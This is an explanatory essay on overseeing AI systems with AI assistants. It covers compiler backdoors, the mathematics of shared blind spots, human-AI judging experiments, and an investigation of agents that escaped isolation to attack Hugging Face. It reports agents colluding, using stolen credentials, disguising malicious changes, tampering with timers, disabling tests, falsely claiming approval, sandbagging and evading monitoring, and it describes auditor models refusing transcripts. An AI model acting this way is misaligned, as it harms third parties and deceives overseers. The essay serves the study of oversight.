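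Bergmann's account doesn't cover Roxanne's case, as the encyclopedia points out. She has no doubts about her gauge and simply doesn't know whether it is reliable. Her mistake is to run a test that couldn't have failed. Overseers have to avoid this mistake and also deal with reasonable doubts about their AI tools.

### The compiler that hides its own fault

In a famous case from computer security, the tool that people would use to look for a fault puts the fault back. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the old version to produce the new one.

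"Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes what could go wrong. A saboteur changes a compiler so that it recognises two programs. When it translates the login program, it adds a secret way in. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler. The saboteur then deletes every trace of the changes from the source code, so people who read it will find nothing wrong. If they build a new compiler from it as a precaution, they will use the sabotaged one to do so, and the new compiler will have the same fault.

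Thompson concluded that no amount of inspecting source code protects people from machine code they can't trust. He used the compiler as his example, but said he could have used other programs that handle programs, or even the instructions built into the hardware. People can always check one level further down, but they need a tool for that check too.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a partial reply, which he called diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005 and treated it at length in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is one that supposedly came from translating its own source code with itself. The test then has four steps:

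1. The tester takes the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler that other people wrote.
2. They translate the source code with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler, which should behave as the source code prescribes. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way.
3. They use the new compiler to translate the same source code once more.
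4. They compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, it does the same thing as the new compiler from step 2, which follows the same code. Both then turn the same input into the same output, so the files in step 4 should be identical. If the suspect contains a change that isn't in the source code, the files will differ. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one that had been deliberately sabotaged.

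The method assumes that the second compiler is independent enough of the first not to insert the same sabotage when it translates this particular source code, though it may have other faults. A saboteur who had coordinated the corruption of both compilers would escape detection. The tester can make this harder by repeating the procedure with a third compiler from another origin. Even then, a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, and somebody still has to read the source code to see whether it is harmless.

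Overseers of AI can copy part of this. They can choose a second assistant that is unlikely to share the particular fault they are worried about, even if it is worse in other ways. They can't copy the last step, in which a simple program compares the files, because that step depends on an honest compiler having exactly one right answer. Two honest language models will describe the same transcript in different words, and may reach different verdicts on a hard case. A small program can check some kinds of work, such as certain mathematical proofs. But for most of what they want to know, overseers have to judge how much evidence the agreement between two assistants provides.

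### What a novice can learn from experts who agree

Goldman discusses a human version of this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). A novice hears two experts disagree about a question that the novice can't answer. Goldman considers five things that might help the novice choose between them: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

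Most of these raise the problem again in some form. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them, but a skilled debater can be wrong. Third parties can vouch for an expert, for example by awarding a degree, but the novice has to trust them too. Goldman thought a track record could be especially useful, although it seems a novice would need expertise to judge whether past claims were right.

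He answered that a novice who can't judge a claim at one time may be able to judge it at another. Long before an eclipse, only people who know astronomy can judge a prediction of it, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether it was right. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, the novice has good reason to believe that the astronomer knows something, even without understanding how. Outside checks on an assistant work the same way when its claims have consequences that a person can observe.

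Goldman also asked how much weight a novice should give to many people agreeing with one expert. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement gives the novice no further evidence, because they would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong. The weight of a second person's agreement depends on how much more likely they are to agree with the first if the claim is true than if it is false. The second person doesn't have to be wholly independent, but they need some ability of their own to tell truth from error. The same reasoning can be used to calculate how much weight an assistant's verdict deserves.

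### What a favourable verdict is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer has to judge an AI system and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims people don't want it to have. An assistant examines the system and reports either "fine" or "problem". The assistant ordinarily reports "problem" for 90% of misaligned systems and 5% of sound ones. But if the system is misaligned, there is a probability *c* that the assistant shares the fault that caused the misalignment, in which case it always reports "fine".

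If 200 of 1,000 systems are misaligned and the assistant never shares the fault (*c* = 0), it misses 20 of the 200 and passes 760 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 780 systems it calls "fine", 20 are misaligned, or 2.6%. A favourable verdict therefore lowers the overseer's estimated risk of misalignment from 20% to 2.6%.

If *c* is 0.5, the assistant shares the fault of 100 of the misaligned systems and passes them all. It also passes 10 of the other 100 through ordinary error. So 110 of the 870 systems that pass are misaligned, or 12.6%. If *c* is 1, all 200 misaligned systems pass, and they make up 20.8% of the systems that pass.

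This last figure is slightly higher than the 20% the overseer started with, because misaligned systems now always pass while a few sound ones fail through false alarms. Passing is therefore a slightly bad sign. If the shared fault made the assistant say "fine" about every system, sound or not, the figure would be exactly 20%, and the overseer would learn nothing from the verdict. With *c* at 0.5, that assumption gives 12.4% instead of 12.6%, so the choice of assumption hardly matters here.

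The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which in this case says that the probability of misalignment after a favourable verdict is the share of all favourable verdicts that go to misaligned systems. Let *p* be the probability of misalignment at the start, *d* the rate at which an assistant ordinarily catches misalignment, *f* its rate of false alarms and *n* the number of assistants. Suppose that a shared fault affects all *n* of them together and that they otherwise err independently. A misaligned system then passes every assistant with probability

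A = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

The first term covers the cases in which the assistants share the fault, and the second those in which they don't but all miss it anyway. A sound system passes every assistant with probability

B = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If all the assistants report "fine", the probability that the system is misaligned is therefore

*p*A ÷ (*p*A + (1 − *p*)B)

With the numbers above, this gives the following results.

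| Assistants, all reporting "fine" | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 12.7% | 22.6% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 4.0% | 17.3% | 29.5% |

When there is no shared fault, extra assistants help a lot, and three of them reduce the risk to about one in 3,400. When *c* is 0.5, three assistants are no better than one. The extra assistants almost eliminate the ordinary misses, but those were only a small part of the problem, and adding assistants does nothing about cases where they all share the fault.

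Ten favourable verdicts are worse news than three. If ten assistants independently examined a sound system, at least one would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time. When none does, the overseer should begin to suspect that something is making them all say "fine". If the shared fault also prevented false alarms, ten favourable verdicts would be less worrying, but adding more assistants would bring the probability back towards the original 20%.

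The formula also shows the limit of what adding or improving assistants of the same kind can achieve. Even if they never raised a false alarm and caught every fault they didn't share, the probability of misalignment after a favourable verdict would be *pc* ÷ (*pc* + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.5, that is 11.1%. To reduce it further, the overseer has to make a shared fault less likely or find a test that doesn't share the fault.

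Either would help considerably. If the developer of a single assistant improves it to catch 99% of the faults it doesn't share, instead of 90%, the risk after a favourable verdict falls from 12.6% to 11.7%. If the developer halves *c* to 0.25 instead, the risk falls to 7.9%. With three assistants that either all share the fault or all lack it, the risk is 12.7%, about the same as with one. If each has its own separate 50% chance of sharing the fault, the risk is 4.6%. The overseer could also follow the three assistants that share the fault together with one independent test. Even if that test catches only 60% of misaligned systems, with the same 5% of false alarms, a pass lowers the risk from 12.7% to 5.8%.

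A shared fault weakens an assistant's alarms less than its favourable verdicts. With one assistant and *c* at 0.5, the assistant flags 90 misaligned systems out of the original 1,000, along with 40 sound ones. A flagged system therefore has a 69% probability of being misaligned, compared with 82% when there is no shared fault. So an overseer can take an alarm seriously and investigate it, even when the assistant's reassurance is weak evidence. This assumes that the assistant isn't raising false alarms on purpose, for example to discredit a rival system or waste the overseer's time.

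In practice, *c* is hard to estimate. An overseer can estimate how often an assistant catches faults by giving it systems with known faults, but these will mostly be faults that people thought of and knew how to create. An assistant can catch nine in ten of them and still miss every fault that it has itself. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. This suggests that having a different maker isn't enough to make *c* zero, though the overlap on multiple-choice questions doesn't give a value for *c*.

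The calculation also treats *c* as fixed. This is reasonable for a bias from training, but a scheming assistant could make *c* look like zero on every test system and cover only for a system whose aims it shared.

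## What do experiments show about judging AI with AI help?

An amplified overseer can go wrong if the assistant misjudges the overseen system or if the overseer makes poor use of what the assistant reports. Researchers have mostly tested for these failures separately, either by giving people AI help and counting the mistakes they still make, or by giving AI judges material that people have already labelled.

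To score the results, experimenters have to know the right answers. This is awkward, because overseers need help most where nobody knows them. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes two ways round the problem. In the one he recommends, the experimenters plant flaws:

1. They take a real request and the answer an AI gave to it.
2. A person or an AI makes a second version of the answer, with a subtle flaw in it.
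3. Each evaluator sees only one of the two versions, chosen at random, and works either alone or with an assistant.
4. The experimenters compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without the assistant.

The other way, known as sandwiching, uses questions too hard for the participants but not for experts. Leike considers it less general because it works only where there are experts to trust.

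Someone in Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to recognise tampering instead of mistakes, and Leike agreed that this was a problem. If an AI planted the flaw, an AI assistant might be especially good at noticing the tampering, but this skill would be useless against mistakes that nobody planted.

### AI critics

Leike's hope rests on the idea that evaluating something is easier than producing it. A programmer may read a large program and miss a bug. If an AI points to the line and gives an input on which the program fails, the programmer can check the claim much faster than they could search the whole program. Leike concedes exceptions, such as in cryptography, but thinks the idea holds for most work that matters here, including research.

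*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people find flaws in summaries. Leike reports that people found more flaws with the criticisms than without them, whether the summary came from an AI, a person, or a person who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. He describes the effect as still fairly small and says the planted flaws may not have been hard to find.

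OpenAI later trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

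These are good results for AI assistance, but they depend on a person being able to check each criticism. A false criticism wastes the person's time but doesn't have to change their verdict. If the critic misses a flaw, the person is no worse off than they were without it, as long as they don't treat the lack of criticism as evidence that the work is sound.

### Teams that do better than their members

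An influential test of sandwiching, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), seemed to show that people could also judge harder answers if they talked to a model. Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. People working with the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

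In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the records of these conversations. On the questions that tested factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's group repeated the experiment with a stronger model. It didn't appear on a second set of questions, about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

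Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that talking to the model did harm. But they fit a simpler explanation of the pairs' success, in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they get 55% right. The model gets 70% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they get 82% right (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%). That beats both the model and the person alone, even though the person corrected the model only on questions they could already answer. As the questions get harder, the share the person knows falls towards zero, and their score with the model falls towards the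 model's 70%.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions with two options. The questions were so hard that people without help would mostly have been guessing. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could talk to it freely were right 69% of the time. Another group also saw arguments the model had written for each answer, and they were right 73% of the time, which is too close to 75% to count as a difference. So people would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers.

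A much larger analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, found a similar result. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, although this was no longer clear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Working together tended to hurt performance when the task was making decisions and help when it was creating content. The team usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

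Overseers of advanced AI are increasingly in the second position, but they can't leave the verdict to an AI whose trustworthiness is in question. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for their purpose, because someone who always agrees with a model that is right 95% of the time scores 95% and catches none of its errors. The measures that matter are how many of the model's wrong answers a person rejects and how many right answers they reject by mistake.

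### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people had more time and better means of checking. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. For every question, the participants went through the same steps:

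1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasons. They knew that these answers were right most of the time but not always. (In fact 75% were right.)
3. Half of the participants also got a list of six points to look into. GPT-4 had written these to help people check that particular answer.
4. They gave their probabilities again.
5. They searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

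The participants who had only GPT-4's answer got 74% right. Those who also had its advice on how to check the answer got 73%, which is no real difference. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have got 75% right without doing about 16 hours of research.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Many participants said they believed the AI because they had found nothing that contradicted it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Their reasoning would have been sound if they had been likely to find any contradiction, but 20 minutes is not long for a layperson to find the one exception to a rule of evidence that decides a case.

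GPT-4's advice was meant to help people check its answers. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer. A later analysis of the data found that people with the advice became just as confident in the wrong answers as people without it, and slightly less confident in the right ones. GPT-4 was poor at locating its own mistakes, so its help could fail even without any deception.

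The participants wrote down their own view before they saw the model's. Some researchers recommend this to keep people from being swayed, but it can't do much for those who don't know the subject and whose first view is a guess.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on people who weren't experts. More elaborate methods might do better. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In several experiments, judges did better after a debate than after hearing one model argue for one answer. But in those experiments the single model was assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored only 50%. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually correct, so it is much harder for judges to do better than they would by always agreeing with it. Recchia and colleagues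 knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any of these more elaborate methods had done so when the assistant was one of the most advanced models.

The models in these experiments date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes that laypeople could find by searching, and they write more convincingly, so people probably don't find it any easier now to tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Experts reviewing work in their own field have an advantage because they can reject a bad argument without looking it up.

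Recchia and colleagues also point out that an overseer can be influenced by a model's answer without seeing it. An overseer judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be safe already knows what the model would say, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things.

### Learning to get approval, and tiring of giving it

People's mistakes in judging AI can also change the AI, because developers train models on human ratings. A good rating for a wrong answer trains the model to give more answers like it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted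 wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The training rewarded answers that people approved of, and making an answer look right is often easier than making it right. An assistant trained on overseers' ratings of how helpful its reports are could learn to mislead the overseers in the same way.

Most experiments last minutes or weeks, but overseers work for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the better a machine works, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails.

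AI agents often stop to ask the user for permission. Users who approve one request after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that its code is correct if it passes the tests. People also lose skills they no longer use, and beginners may never learn them. If the developer then trains the next model on what these tired users approved, the training data will reflect their careless oversight.

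This position paper brings together earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from users' accounts of their own experience. It gives good reasons to expect overseers to get worse with time but doesn't measure how fast this happens. It recommends that developers build in pauses that make people think, and that employers rotate their overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and let them keep practising the work that the AI has taken over. All of these measures take time, and most overseers turned to AI to save time.

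### Judges that make the same mistakes

The second link is between the assistant and the overseen system, where the main worry is shared bias. CAPA, a similarity measure by Goel and colleagues, divides two models' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The simpler formula described earlier does the same, but CAPA calculates observed agreement and chance agreement differently.

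To get the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and *k* the number of options. Then

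chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) ÷ (*k* − 1)

The first term covers cases where two unrelated models are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

For example, two models might each assign 100% probability to every answer they give and be right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. Their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong options, they always agree and their similarity is 1. If they fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, they agree on only 80% of the questions and their similarity is about 0.42. The simpler formula would give 1 in both cases, although one model would confirm the other's mistakes only in the first.

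Goel and colleagues gave 8,707 exam questions to 39 models, both with and without multiple-choice options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine models then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. It therefore ranked the small Qwen model higher, even though that model had answered only 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 51% for the Llama model.

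The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the nine judges, where 1 means that marks rise exactly in step with similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and tended to be weaker for larger ones.

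These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that they don't establish the cause. Establishing it would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows a good way to do this. Exam questions are also very different from transcripts. Two models that share a false belief about chemistry may still both recognise an agent that is cheating. Overseers want to know whether models share blind spots about bad conduct, and similarity on exams is only weak evidence of that.

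The studies of favouritism within model families described earlier also had conflicting results, so an overseer can't assume that an assistant is or isn't biased towards models from its own family. The overseer would have to test the assistant on the kind of material it will read.

### How well AI auditors read transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) can be used to test methods of judging AI. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models that worked on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour that could spoil a test of the model.

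METR looked mainly for reward hacking and sandbagging. Its 103 examples of reward hacking occurred naturally. METR found them by following up suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having an AI sort transcripts. A person then checked each example. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do badly on purpose without revealing this in its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit the mentions out, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

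The AI auditors read each transcript in pieces and gave it a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best. For a randomly chosen pair of transcripts, one with reward hacking and one harmless, GPT-5 scored the one with reward hacking higher 96% of the time. For sandbagging, it scored the sandbagging transcript higher 91% of the time.

An overseer also has to decide how high a score must be before a person looks at the transcript. METR thought its staff could cope with an auditor that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

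Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's instructions to the auditors to make the results comparable. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the transcripts. Different instructions would probably have prevented this, but such refusals are a risk for overseers who rely on one supplier.

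A year of progress seems to have helped a good deal with detecting reward hacking but hardly at all with detecting sandbagging. The figures are rough because there are few natural examples, but METR's results suggest a reason for the difference. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, auditors detected reward hacking about as well as before, because an agent's cheating usually shows in its code. They got worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that pretends to be confused produces the same wrong answer as one that is confused. Even a better auditor can't detect sandbagging if the transcript contains no evidence of it.

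The readability of the reasoning mattered less. METR had an AI rewrite it to be shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or in a mixture of languages, and the auditors did about equally well. They depended on the agent writing down what it was doing, in whatever style.

The auditors also made some simple errors. One agent, which had to make a program run faster, replaced the scoring program's clock so that only a thousandth of the real time appeared to have passed. It explained the trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR thinks better instructions and stronger models would prevent many such failures.

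### What a flag is worth

How often an auditor's flags are right depends partly on how common bad transcripts are. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, it flags 800 of those, along with 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of its 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are right.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad ones missed |
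|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 200 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 400 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,000 |

In the part of METR's collection that people reviewed, 62% of the transcripts are bad, because METR looked for bad ones. At the same error rates, about 96% of the flags there would be right. If an overseer tested an auditor on such a collection and then used it on ordinary transcripts, a smaller share of its flags would be right, because bad transcripts are rarer there.

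Real rates of misbehaviour are probably near the middle of the table, at least for some behaviours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real coding sessions with AI agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, and some quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

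These rates come from AI auditors. According to the LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted the definitions of each behaviour, people corrected the drafts and checked samples of the results, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a sceptic and reviewed every case flagged as severe.

A second model can help a lot with false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first auditor and its mistakes are independent. Of the 5,750 flags in the example, it would confirm 640 of the 800 correct ones and about 248 of the 4,950 wrong ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. It would also reject the other 160 correct flags. If it instead makes the same mistakes as the first auditor, it confirms every flag and the figure stays at 14%. Either way, it finds none of the 200 bad transcripts that the first auditor missed,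 because it checks only flagged transcripts.

If nobody filters the flags, people have to read all 5,750 flagged transcripts. At half an hour each, this would take one person about 72 working weeks. Six flags in seven would be wrong, which would be likely to cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. For half of the flags to be right, the auditor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of the harmless transcripts while still catching 80% of the bad ones. METR says its auditors have a lot of room for improvement where people can accept only very few false alarms.

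Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off. The more of the bad transcripts they tried to catch, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

An overseer can make such an estimate without knowing which flags are right. If *d* is the share of bad transcripts that the auditor catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

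share that is bad = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the correct rate of 1%. But when bad behaviour is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, *f*. If *f* is really 5% but the overseer believes it is 5.5%, the estimate falls to about 0.3%, and if they believe it is 4.5%, the estimate rises to about 1.7%. So the method works well for common behaviours, but it works for rare ones only if somebody has measured *f* very precisely on similar transcripts.

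Comparing two systems is safer. If the same auditor reads transcripts from both with the same error rates, most of the error in *f* cancels when the overseer subtracts one estimate from the other. This fails if the auditor is more lenient towards one system, for example because that system is related to the auditor. The favoured system would then appear to behave better, and the overseer would see nothing unusual in the numbers. Hall and Thompson have started to study whether models audit their own company's models fairly.

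A person also has to judge the auditor's flags. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who looked for evidence against an AI's answer and found none became more confident in it. Someone who reads a long transcript with the auditor's accusation already in mind may likewise see confirmation in details they would otherwise have thought harmless. Nobody reads the transcripts the auditor didn't flag unless the overseer samples them at random.

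### Deceptive systems and deceptive assistants

Most of these experiments measure error or bias. The model in Recchia's experiment was sometimes wrong but wasn't trying to fool the participants. The flaws in the OpenAI studies' summaries and programs were either accidental or planted by people. Goel and Kim measured overlapping mistakes. Wen's models did mislead people, and their training rewarded them for it, but this isn't evidence that they pursued aims of their own.

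METR's sandbagging transcripts come closer to deception, since the agent underperforms on purpose and hides this from the user. But the agent was told to do so, and METR says the examples are often obvious. An agent that sandbagged for its own reasons, and knew somebody might read its reasoning, could be much harder to catch. METR expects some sandbagging to leave no trace in any single transcript, because the agent behaves like a weaker model. METR therefore advises against relying on transcripts to detect sandbagging, and regards a good score on its collection as neither necessary nor sufficient for catching real misconduct.

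*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test, in which one team prepared models that hid their abilities and another tried to tell them from ordinary models but couldn't do so reliably. No method based only on behaviour could detect the models that were good at imitating a weaker one. Training the models on a single correct solution could recover the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

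Anthropic, which uses its existing Claude models to help build and assess new ones, reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an AI auditing agent examined five models, correctly identified the three that were set up to commit sabotage, and didn't accuse the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give the right answer for all five only one time in 32, so this was probably not luck. Anthropic concludes that its audits would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. That conclusion doesn't extend to covert sabotage, and the covert models did well in the other test.

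In all of these tests, the overseen system was the deceiver, and the assistant, as far as anyone knew, was helping as well as it could. None of the tests included an assistant that covered for a system with aims like its own. A good score on METR's transcripts wouldn't rule out such an assistant either, because METR has published 7,179 of the transcripts and newer models may have been trained on them.

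## What happened when investigators used AI to examine AI?

Unlike experimenters, people who investigate a real incident don't know in advance which transcripts contain cheating, so they learn how good their AI analysts are mainly from the mistakes they happen to catch. The outside investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful case because the investigators described those mistakes, and their remaining doubts, at length.

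In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### Six days on site

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they concealed anything, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour originated in training.

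The team had planned to stay two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show what attackers did, but not how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the team raised questions about the data in two drafts, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the place where the agents had left their messages. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The team also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

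The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for its models. The team used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was lost, except where noted in the report. The investigators also had a reason to be gentle, because they knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

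### A thousand pages of AI analysis

METR calls the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the reading "analysis agents". Each often divided its task among other agents, which could divide it again. They searched the transcripts for patterns and passed a small number of interesting passages up to the investigators. Anything a lower-level agent judged unimportant was unlikely to reach a person.

At first, the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with hacking hindered the investigation. OpenAI switched them off for the team and also supplied a version of the model with fewer restrictions, which did some of the analysis. The company under investigation therefore provided and adjusted the model used to investigate it, and paid for its use. The team had little choice, because only OpenAI could lift the model's restrictions. OpenAI also raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million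 to 400 million tokens a minute. At a common rate of three-quarters of a word per token, 400 million tokens is about as much text as a person could read in ten years of full-time work.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Three people would each have had to read at least 55 pages a day to get through them, on top of interviews, experiments and writing. METR found that the pages were often hard to understand and often left out what mattered most. The investigators tried to check samples against the transcripts, but a message or a line of reasoning was hard to understand without a lot of context. Until their third visit, they thought a label in the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was usually one agent's name. METR concedes that in practice the team had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

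### Errors, coloured impressions and possible deceit

METR's report explains why it worried about error, bias and deception in its analysts.

The evidence for honest error is the most direct. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other mistakes remain. The ones people caught may be unrepresentative, because a gap in a graph is easier to spot than a wrong detail in a plausible account of what one agent did.

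GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could bias the investigators' impressions. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second analysis agent review the episode, it replied that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent that submitted the change had approval from the other agents on the message board and might, as far as it knew, have had the project owner's approval too.

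The other agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval was no excuse. A second opinion from the same model moved the account further from the truth, as one would expect if the two analysts shared a bias. METR didn't see either analyst lie outright and has no specific evidence that they played down the behaviour on purpose.

This bias distorts different findings in different directions. If the analysts tended to be charitable, the agents' conduct was probably at least as bad as described. But METR also worried that the analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Readers therefore have more reason to be cautious about the analysts' accounts when judging what groups of AI agents can achieve than when judging whether these agents broke the rules.

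Deceit is the hardest of the three to assess. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part in the attack had cooperated on things they knew were unwanted. METR thought reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make an analysis agent more likely to do the same. The team noticed no lies, but METR isn't confident the team would have noticed any.

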